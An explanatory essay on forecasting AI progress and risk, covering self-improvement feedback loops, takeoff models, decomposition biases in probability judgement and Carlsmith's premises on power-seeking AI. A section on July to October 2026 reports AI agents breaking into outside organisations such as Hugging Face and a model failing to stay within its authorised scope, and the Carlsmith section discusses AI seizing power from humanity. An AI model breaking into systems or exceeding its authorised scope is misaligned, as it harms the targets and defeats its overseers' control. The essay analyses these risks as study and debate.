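The same thing could happen to the adoption precedents. Employers redesigned jobs around the personal computer partly because they expected to use similar machines for years. An employer who expects next year's AI system to need no redesign has a reason to wait. Adoption could then slow because AI is improving quickly, the opposite of what a forecaster would predict from earlier technologies. To anticipate this, she would have to ask what employers are trying to achieve and what they expect, since she can't infer either from their past purchases.

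### From capability to chips and back

In the most important feedback loop in AI, better systems bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and researchers needed to build better systems. Better systems also help with AI research directly, which creates a shorter loop.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent more capability brings in 0.8 percent more revenue, 1 percent more revenue buys 1 percent more chips, and 1 percent more chips adds 0.5 percent to capability. The loop's strength is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so each gain produces a further gain 40 percent as large.

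Cunningham and colleagues want to know when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. For the research loop, the condition is:

r × e × k > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve in the long run as research effort increases, e is how much research effort increases as AI improves, and k is how much AI improves as algorithms improve. They estimate r at 1 and k at about 6.5, so e must be at least 0.15. This means each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

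The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

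This conclusion is fragile because the threshold could be too high. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of ten times. That estimate would make r 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The fourfold gain is also very likely an overestimate, as the paper acknowledges, and a smaller gain would put the true figure further below the threshold. In a note for METR on an earlier version, two of the paper's economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

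A loop can also have a large effect without reaching the threshold. At 9 percent, the research loop has about 0.6 of the required strength. By the arithmetic that applied to solar panels, progress would eventually be 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as without feedback. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. Either way, a forecaster who leaves out AI's contribution to research will underestimate AI's ability. These figures exclude the loop through revenue, which would add to the total but which Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated.

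Looking at one company at a time could also mislead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research groups that share improvements, and finds that the whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single group is. In the same model, self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates, and fast progress can occur without self-amplification.

### Models that keep the parts together

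Some researchers avoid separate forecasts by simulating the whole system. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of mental work to all of it. He measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms, and guesses that AI able to do all mental work needs 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20 percent. His model simulates how AI that does part of the work speeds up the growth of effective compute.

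If effective compute grew tenfold every year regardless of what AI could do, the gap would take four years to close. If feedback increased the pace by 50% each year (another invented number), it would take about 2.7 years. A forecaster who extended the compute trend without accounting for feedback would predict a date more than a year too late.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also connects AI development to the wider economy. Automation raises output, and the model calculates how much of that output is invested in further AI. A piecewise forecast would instead estimate that investment from precedents such as railways or fibre-optic cables. The model includes adjustment costs, which limit how quickly investment can grow.

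The link between revenue and investment is looser than either model might imply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI laboratories get most of their budgets from investors rather than current sales. Investors' expectations can therefore sustain the loop for years, but it can weaken suddenly if they change their minds, even if the technology keeps improving.

### July to October 2026

In summer and autumn 2026, safety problems disrupted both training and releases, which shows how one component can affect others. After its agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After further incidents,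 OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several laboratories, but Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

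A failure of human control therefore slowed work on AI's abilities, kept a product from customers and drew lawmakers' attention. A forecast of GPT-6.1 Astra's release based on OpenAI's earlier schedule would have been wrong for a reason unrelated to how hard the model was to build.

So far, control seems to have had little effect on investment, though the evidence covers only three months. The four big technology companies barely changed their spending plans between July and October. In late September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Other releases, including Claude Opus 5.5, also went ahead.

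These events also show that feedback can slow AI down. More capable agents attract revenue, but they can also cause worse incidents, which lead to pauses and stricter rules. A forecast that includes only the loop from capability to revenue to chips and back will overestimate the pace of progress. It is unclear whether this slowing effect will grow as AI becomes more capable, because competition gives each laboratory a reason to keep its pauses short.

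### Which links can a forecaster cut?

A forecaster can test whether a link between parts matters by making the forecast twice, once with the link and once without it. If the result changes by less than her uncertainty about the parts, she can leave the link out. The size of the change depends on how strong the link is and how often it has time to operate. The table shows what an initial gain of 1 becomes when each round of a loop adds a fixed fraction of the previous round's gain.

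| Strength of the loop | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 4.69 |
| 1.1 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 7.72 |

If it takes two years to turn revenue into chips and chips into better models, the first round of that loop won't be finished by late 2027. Someone forecasting only that far ahead can ignore the loop and take investment as given. Simon expected this short-run independence in nearly decomposable systems. A forecast for 2036 covers five rounds, so the forecaster can ignore the loop only if it is very weak. The last two rows of the table lie on either side of the threshold for self-sustaining growth, but they differ by only about 10 percent after one round, so even good data from 2027 or 2028 might not show which side AI is on.

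Some links between the parts look weak enough to ignore for now. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. A forecaster could leave public opposition out of a forecast of investment in 2027 and check the figure again each year. She can't ignore the link from ability to adoption over any period, because employers can't give work to systems that can't do it.

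For the links that remain, forecasters usually make conditional forecasts. They describe a few possible worlds, give each a probability and judge the components within each world, as Karger and colleagues did with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. With one hidden factor and two worlds, a forecaster needs 11 probabilities for five components instead of five. If every component can depend on every other, the forecaster needs 31. When feedback between components is strong and lasts many years, forecasters need a joint model such as GATE.

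Conditional forecasts have fewer precedents to draw on for each scenario. A joint model avoids this by assuming how the parts are connected, but one bad assumption can affect every part of the answer. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, changing the estimate of how fast algorithms improve is enough to change the answer from "not yet" to "yes".

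## How much does the answer depend on how the forecast is split?

Splitting a question differently can change a forecaster's answer several-fold, even if she learns nothing new. But people who split the question of AI risk the same way still disagree enormously, so the choice of split explains only part of the disagreement about AI risk.

### Steps and routes

A conjunctive split lists steps that must all happen to produce the outcome. Six steps with an 80 percent chance each give the outcome a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶), while three such steps give it a 51 percent chance (0.8³). A disjunctive split lists routes to the outcome, any one of which is enough. With three independent routes at 20 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

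A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities never contradict each other, gets the same answer from every valid split. If she gives six steps 80 percent each, the product is about 26 percent. If she merges them into three pairs, each pair gets 64 percent, and the product is still about 26 percent. But a forecaster who uses "80 percent" to mean "probably" may give it to large and small steps alike, and then splitting the forecast into more steps lowers the answer.

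A forecaster who never gives any step more than 99 percent can't give more than 37 percent to an outcome that she splits into 100 required steps. If she instead splits the outcome into 100 independent routes and never gives any route less than 1 percent, she must give the outcome at least 63 percent.

Most questions can be split into either steps to success or ways to fail, because each step that must succeed could also fail. If each of three steps has a 20 percent chance of failure, the overall chance of success is 51 percent and the chance of failure is 49 percent.

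### Why people give different answers to the same question

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people use diagrams that sort the possible causes of a problem, such as a car that won't start, into branches. In the experiment, which *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes in detail, students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each cause on a diagram. One group saw six causes, such as the battery and the ignition, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". The share for "other" should have grown to include the causes left off the diagram, but it grew much less.

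| Who answered | "Other" with six causes listed | "Other" with three causes listed | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starter, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starter, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, put about two fifths of the missing share into "other", compared with about a sixth for students who saw the same shortened diagram. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened list, though they still adjusted too little.

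Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram thought the car was less likely to fail overall. The researchers did not check the answers against records of real breakdowns, so the experiments show that people were inconsistent but not which diagram gave better estimates.

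*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers an explanation. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the probability they give to A rather than B depends on how much support they find for each description:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. If someone unpacks A into two specific possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the combined support for A₁ and A₂ is at least s(A) and usually larger. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58 percent. Others gave 18 percent to cancer, 22 percent to heart attacks and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent.

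The same thing happens to doctors. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", with an average of 50 percent for the last. The other half had a longer list that also named three diagnoses the first list had left under "none of the above", including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" an average total of 69 percent. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

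In a second test, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164 percent. When medical students judged only whether a patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 percent. People seem to overestimate whichever outcome a question spells out, but not when the question has two plain alternatives, because it spells out both equally.

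Idson, Krantz and colleagues found exceptions to that last result in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The probabilities of two opposite outcomes added up to more than 100 percent for some pairs and less for others. Unpacking usually raises an estimate, but a forecaster can't correct for this with a fixed discount.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, a 2005 paper by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, describes another source of inconsistency. In five studies, people's probabilities shifted toward an equal split among whatever categories the question listed. Fox and Clemen think people start with an equal split and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

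A simple model of this bias is a weighted average:

J = (1 − w) × p + w/n

J is the probability someone states, p is what she would say without the bias, n is the number of categories and w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. Suppose p is 10 percent for a "yes" on office work in 2036, and w is 0.3 (an invented figure). If the categories are "yes" and "no", she gives "yes" 22 percent. If the question splits "no" into four kinds of failure, she gives "yes" 13 percent. If it splits "yes" into four kinds of success, her answers for those four add up to 31 percent.

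The same pull would distort a chain of steps, because each step is a yes-or-no question and so draws answers toward 50 percent. If six steps should each get 90 percent, the whole chain should get 53 percent. With w at 0.3, the forecaster gives each step 78 percent and the chain 23 percent. If six independent routes should each get 5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds should be 26 percent, but the same bias would raise it to 71 percent.

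A weight of 0.3 may be too high. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated an earlier study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich on how a question's wording suggests categories. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, "hotter" and "not hotter", but they may think of seven if asked whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday. Ding and Feldman called their replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original and some items did not show them. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

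### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known split forecast of AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asked how likely AI systems are, by 2070, to seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe. The systems he considers are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises before it being true.

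| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
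| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5 percent. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would have given 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points would have given just under 2 percent. Few people can tell by introspection whether they think something is 40 or 50 percent likely, so a chain like this can't be precise.

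Carlsmith acknowledges this. His total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he used low and high estimates for the premises, and his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

Yudkowsky objects to forecasts of this kind in general, arguing that anyone can make an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and giving each a moderate probability. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One upset can't show that 2 percent was wrong, but even odds at the sixth stage seem too low, because a candidate who has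 already survived five is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they split a forecast into stages. They don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages went a certain way, they avoid probabilities near 100 percent, and they forget that the outcome could happen without some of the stages.

Carlsmith can answer the first criticism, at least formally, because he made every premise conditional on the earlier ones. He also gave the last premise 95 percent, so he was willing to assign probabilities near 100. The third criticism is harder to answer. Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by AI, such as people using AI to seize power themselves. His 5 percent therefore covers only part of the risk from AI, although readers may take it for the total.

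Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, lists the conditions for a good outcome instead of those for a disaster. He argues that people have to solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, the organisation that builds the AI has to use that solution, and the wider world has to allow it to be used well. Disaster follows if any of these conditions fails. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of a good outcome would be about 12 percent.

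The multiple-stage objection applies to Soares's list too. A society that solves the technical problem may well be careful enough to manage the rest, so the second and third conditions could deserve probabilities much higher than 50 percent once the first is met. A sceptic could also deny that a good outcome needs all three. If companies and governments can usually notice a dangerous system and fix or remove it before it does lasting harm, a good outcome could come about in many ways. The disagreement is then about whether people get a second chance after a failure, which rearranging the list can't settle.

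Soares's pessimism does not depend on his way of splitting the question. He was one of about a dozen people whose reviews of the report were published with their own probabilities, and he arrived at more than 75 percent using Carlsmith's premises. The lowest reviewer's estimate was below 0.001 percent. The reviewers answered the same questions, so most of this gap, a factor of tens of thousands, comes from what they believe about AI.

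*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits nearly the same argument differently. For example, it has a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith partly covers this by limiting his forecast to systems that understand their situation. A forecaster who multiplied probabilities for every claim in the review would have an extra number below 100 percent, and would have to raise some of the others to compensate.

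### One number or many

Carlsmith multiplied a single estimate for each premise. Froolow, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected many people's estimates for the same premises and drew combinations from them at random, which produced a range of possible risks. Most of the simulated risks were low and a few were very high. Froolow's headline figure, about 1.6 percent, is a type of average that gives little weight to the high values.

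For example, suppose a forecaster thinks each of six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 30 or 90 percent, and that the six are independent. The risk then has a 66 percent chance of being 2 percent or less and an 11 percent chance of being above 17 percent. Its ordinary average is 4.7 percent, the same as she would get by giving every premise 60 percent and multiplying.

So replacing single figures with distributions does not by itself lower the probability of a catastrophe. The ordinary average is the right figure for someone who has to decide now what to do about the risk. Froolow's method is still useful because it shows that this average depends on a minority of dangerous cases, which makes research into whether we are in one of them more valuable. The average also depends on the assumption that the premises are independent, and Carlsmith warns that drawing from distributions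 misses some of the correlations. If errors about the premises tend to go in the same direction, the ordinary average rises.

### Calling a part new is also a choice

A forecaster who uses precedents for the familiar parts of AI has to decide how broadly to define each part. If the question is whether people can keep control of a powerful technology, there are hundreds of precedents, and most of them are reassuring. There are almost none if the question is narrowed to software that hides its mistakes. A forecaster can therefore keep or drop a precedent as they wish by describing the part more broadly or more narrowly.

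Suppose that 70 percent of earlier office technologies changed how most offices worked. A forecaster who treats adoption as one familiar component gives AI a 70 percent chance of doing the same. Another forecaster splits adoption into buying the systems, which happened in 90 percent of the old cases, and redesigning jobs around them. He calls the second part new because AI might do the redesigning. Without a precedent, he gives it 50 percent, then multiplies the two to get 45 percent.

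He wrongly treats the lack of a precedent as a reason to say 50 percent. Among the old technologies that offices bought, 78 percent (0.7 / 0.9) went on to change how the offices worked. He should start from that figure for the second part and adjust it only for what he knows about the new mechanism. If AI systems are good at redesigning jobs, he should probably raise his estimate.

The cut-off points within a component matter as well. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts of when AI companies would have an "automated coder", a system able to take over all of their programming. The change came partly from new data and partly from Kokotajlo lowering his estimate of the length of task such a system would need to be able to do, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

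By a rough calculation, cutting the required task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, the expected date comes a little over six months earlier. With METR's longer doubling time of 196 days, it comes about ten months earlier. The project's own model is more complicated than this. Kokotajlo may have had good reasons for the change, and the project openly separated its effect from that of the data. But a reader who saw only the new date could easily think that AI had progressed six months faster than expected.

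Scientists have a similar problem when they analyse data. In 2011 the psychologist Joseph Simmons and two colleagues showed that four common choices, such as when to stop collecting data and which results to report, could together raise the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to about 61 percent. Results can vary even when researchers are honest. In a later project, 29 teams used the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

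A forecaster has more freedom than those teams, who shared a dataset. She chooses the components, their size, their order and which of them count as new, and she usually has an overall answer in mind before she starts. If she expected 20 percent and her first split gives 4, she will probably look for a missing route to the outcome, which she probably wouldn't do if the split had given 20.

### What helps

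The simplest check is to split the question in several ways and compare the answers. Carlsmith, whose original split had six premises, tried a version with three and again got about 5 percent. He did not think this did much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. A better test would be for someone else to write the second split and for a forecaster who hasn't seen the first to assign the probabilities.

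Comparing answers from two splits can also show how strong the pull toward equal shares is. In the office-work example, the forecaster said 22 percent with two categories and 13 percent with five. Under the simple model, only a pull of 0.3 and an underlying belief of 10 percent fit both answers. Real answers will be noisier, and she may remember her first answer, so it would be safer to give the two splits to two similar groups, one each, and compare their averages.

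Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster who lists five ways AI could transform office work should also list several ways it could fail to. Otherwise the side with the longer list will probably get too much weight. The level of detail affects decisions as well as estimates. The researchers described a patient with a headache to medical students. When the description mentioned only a sinus infection as a possible cause, 20 percent of the students wanted a brain scan, compared with 32 percent when it listed four other causes too.

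Scientists limit their freedom by publishing their analysis plans before they see the data, and forecasters could similarly publish their components before they estimate any probabilities. But they might fix the wrong ones. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would differ. They then had the models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times, and looked for the questions on which the forecasts did differ. The two lists overlapped less than if the questions had been assigned to them at random.

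For one game, a model named free throws as a deciding factor, but its forecasts differed on how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier match. The advance questions may just have been more general, and people may be better at this than the models were. The test also measured what the forecasts disagreed about, which isn't necessarily what decides a game. Still, the result is a reason to let forecasters revise their components, as long as they keep forecasting with the old version too. If Kokotajlo published dates for both task lengths every time, readers could see how much of each change came from the data.

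Forecasters can also estimate the whole before they estimate the parts. If a forecaster's direct answer is 20 percent and her six steps multiply to 5 percent, at least one of her estimates is wrong. Six equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 76 percent to multiply to 20 percent, and about 61 percent to multiply to 5 percent. She can then check which steps she could justify raising by that much. If she finds none, she should lower her direct answer. She shouldn't trust the product automatically, because the experiments with language models suggested that splitting a forecast doesn't reliably make it more accurate. She also shouldn't just average the two figures, because that wouldn't show her where the contradiction came from.

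Several answers will usually still remain, and the forecaster should publish them as a range, along with the choices that produce its two ends. Even a range as wide as Carlsmith's 1 to 40 percent can be useful. A government that would pay for precautions against a 1 percent risk of losing control of the world can act without waiting for a narrower range. One that would act only above 10 percent needs to know which premises could raise the total above that level, and can fund research on them.
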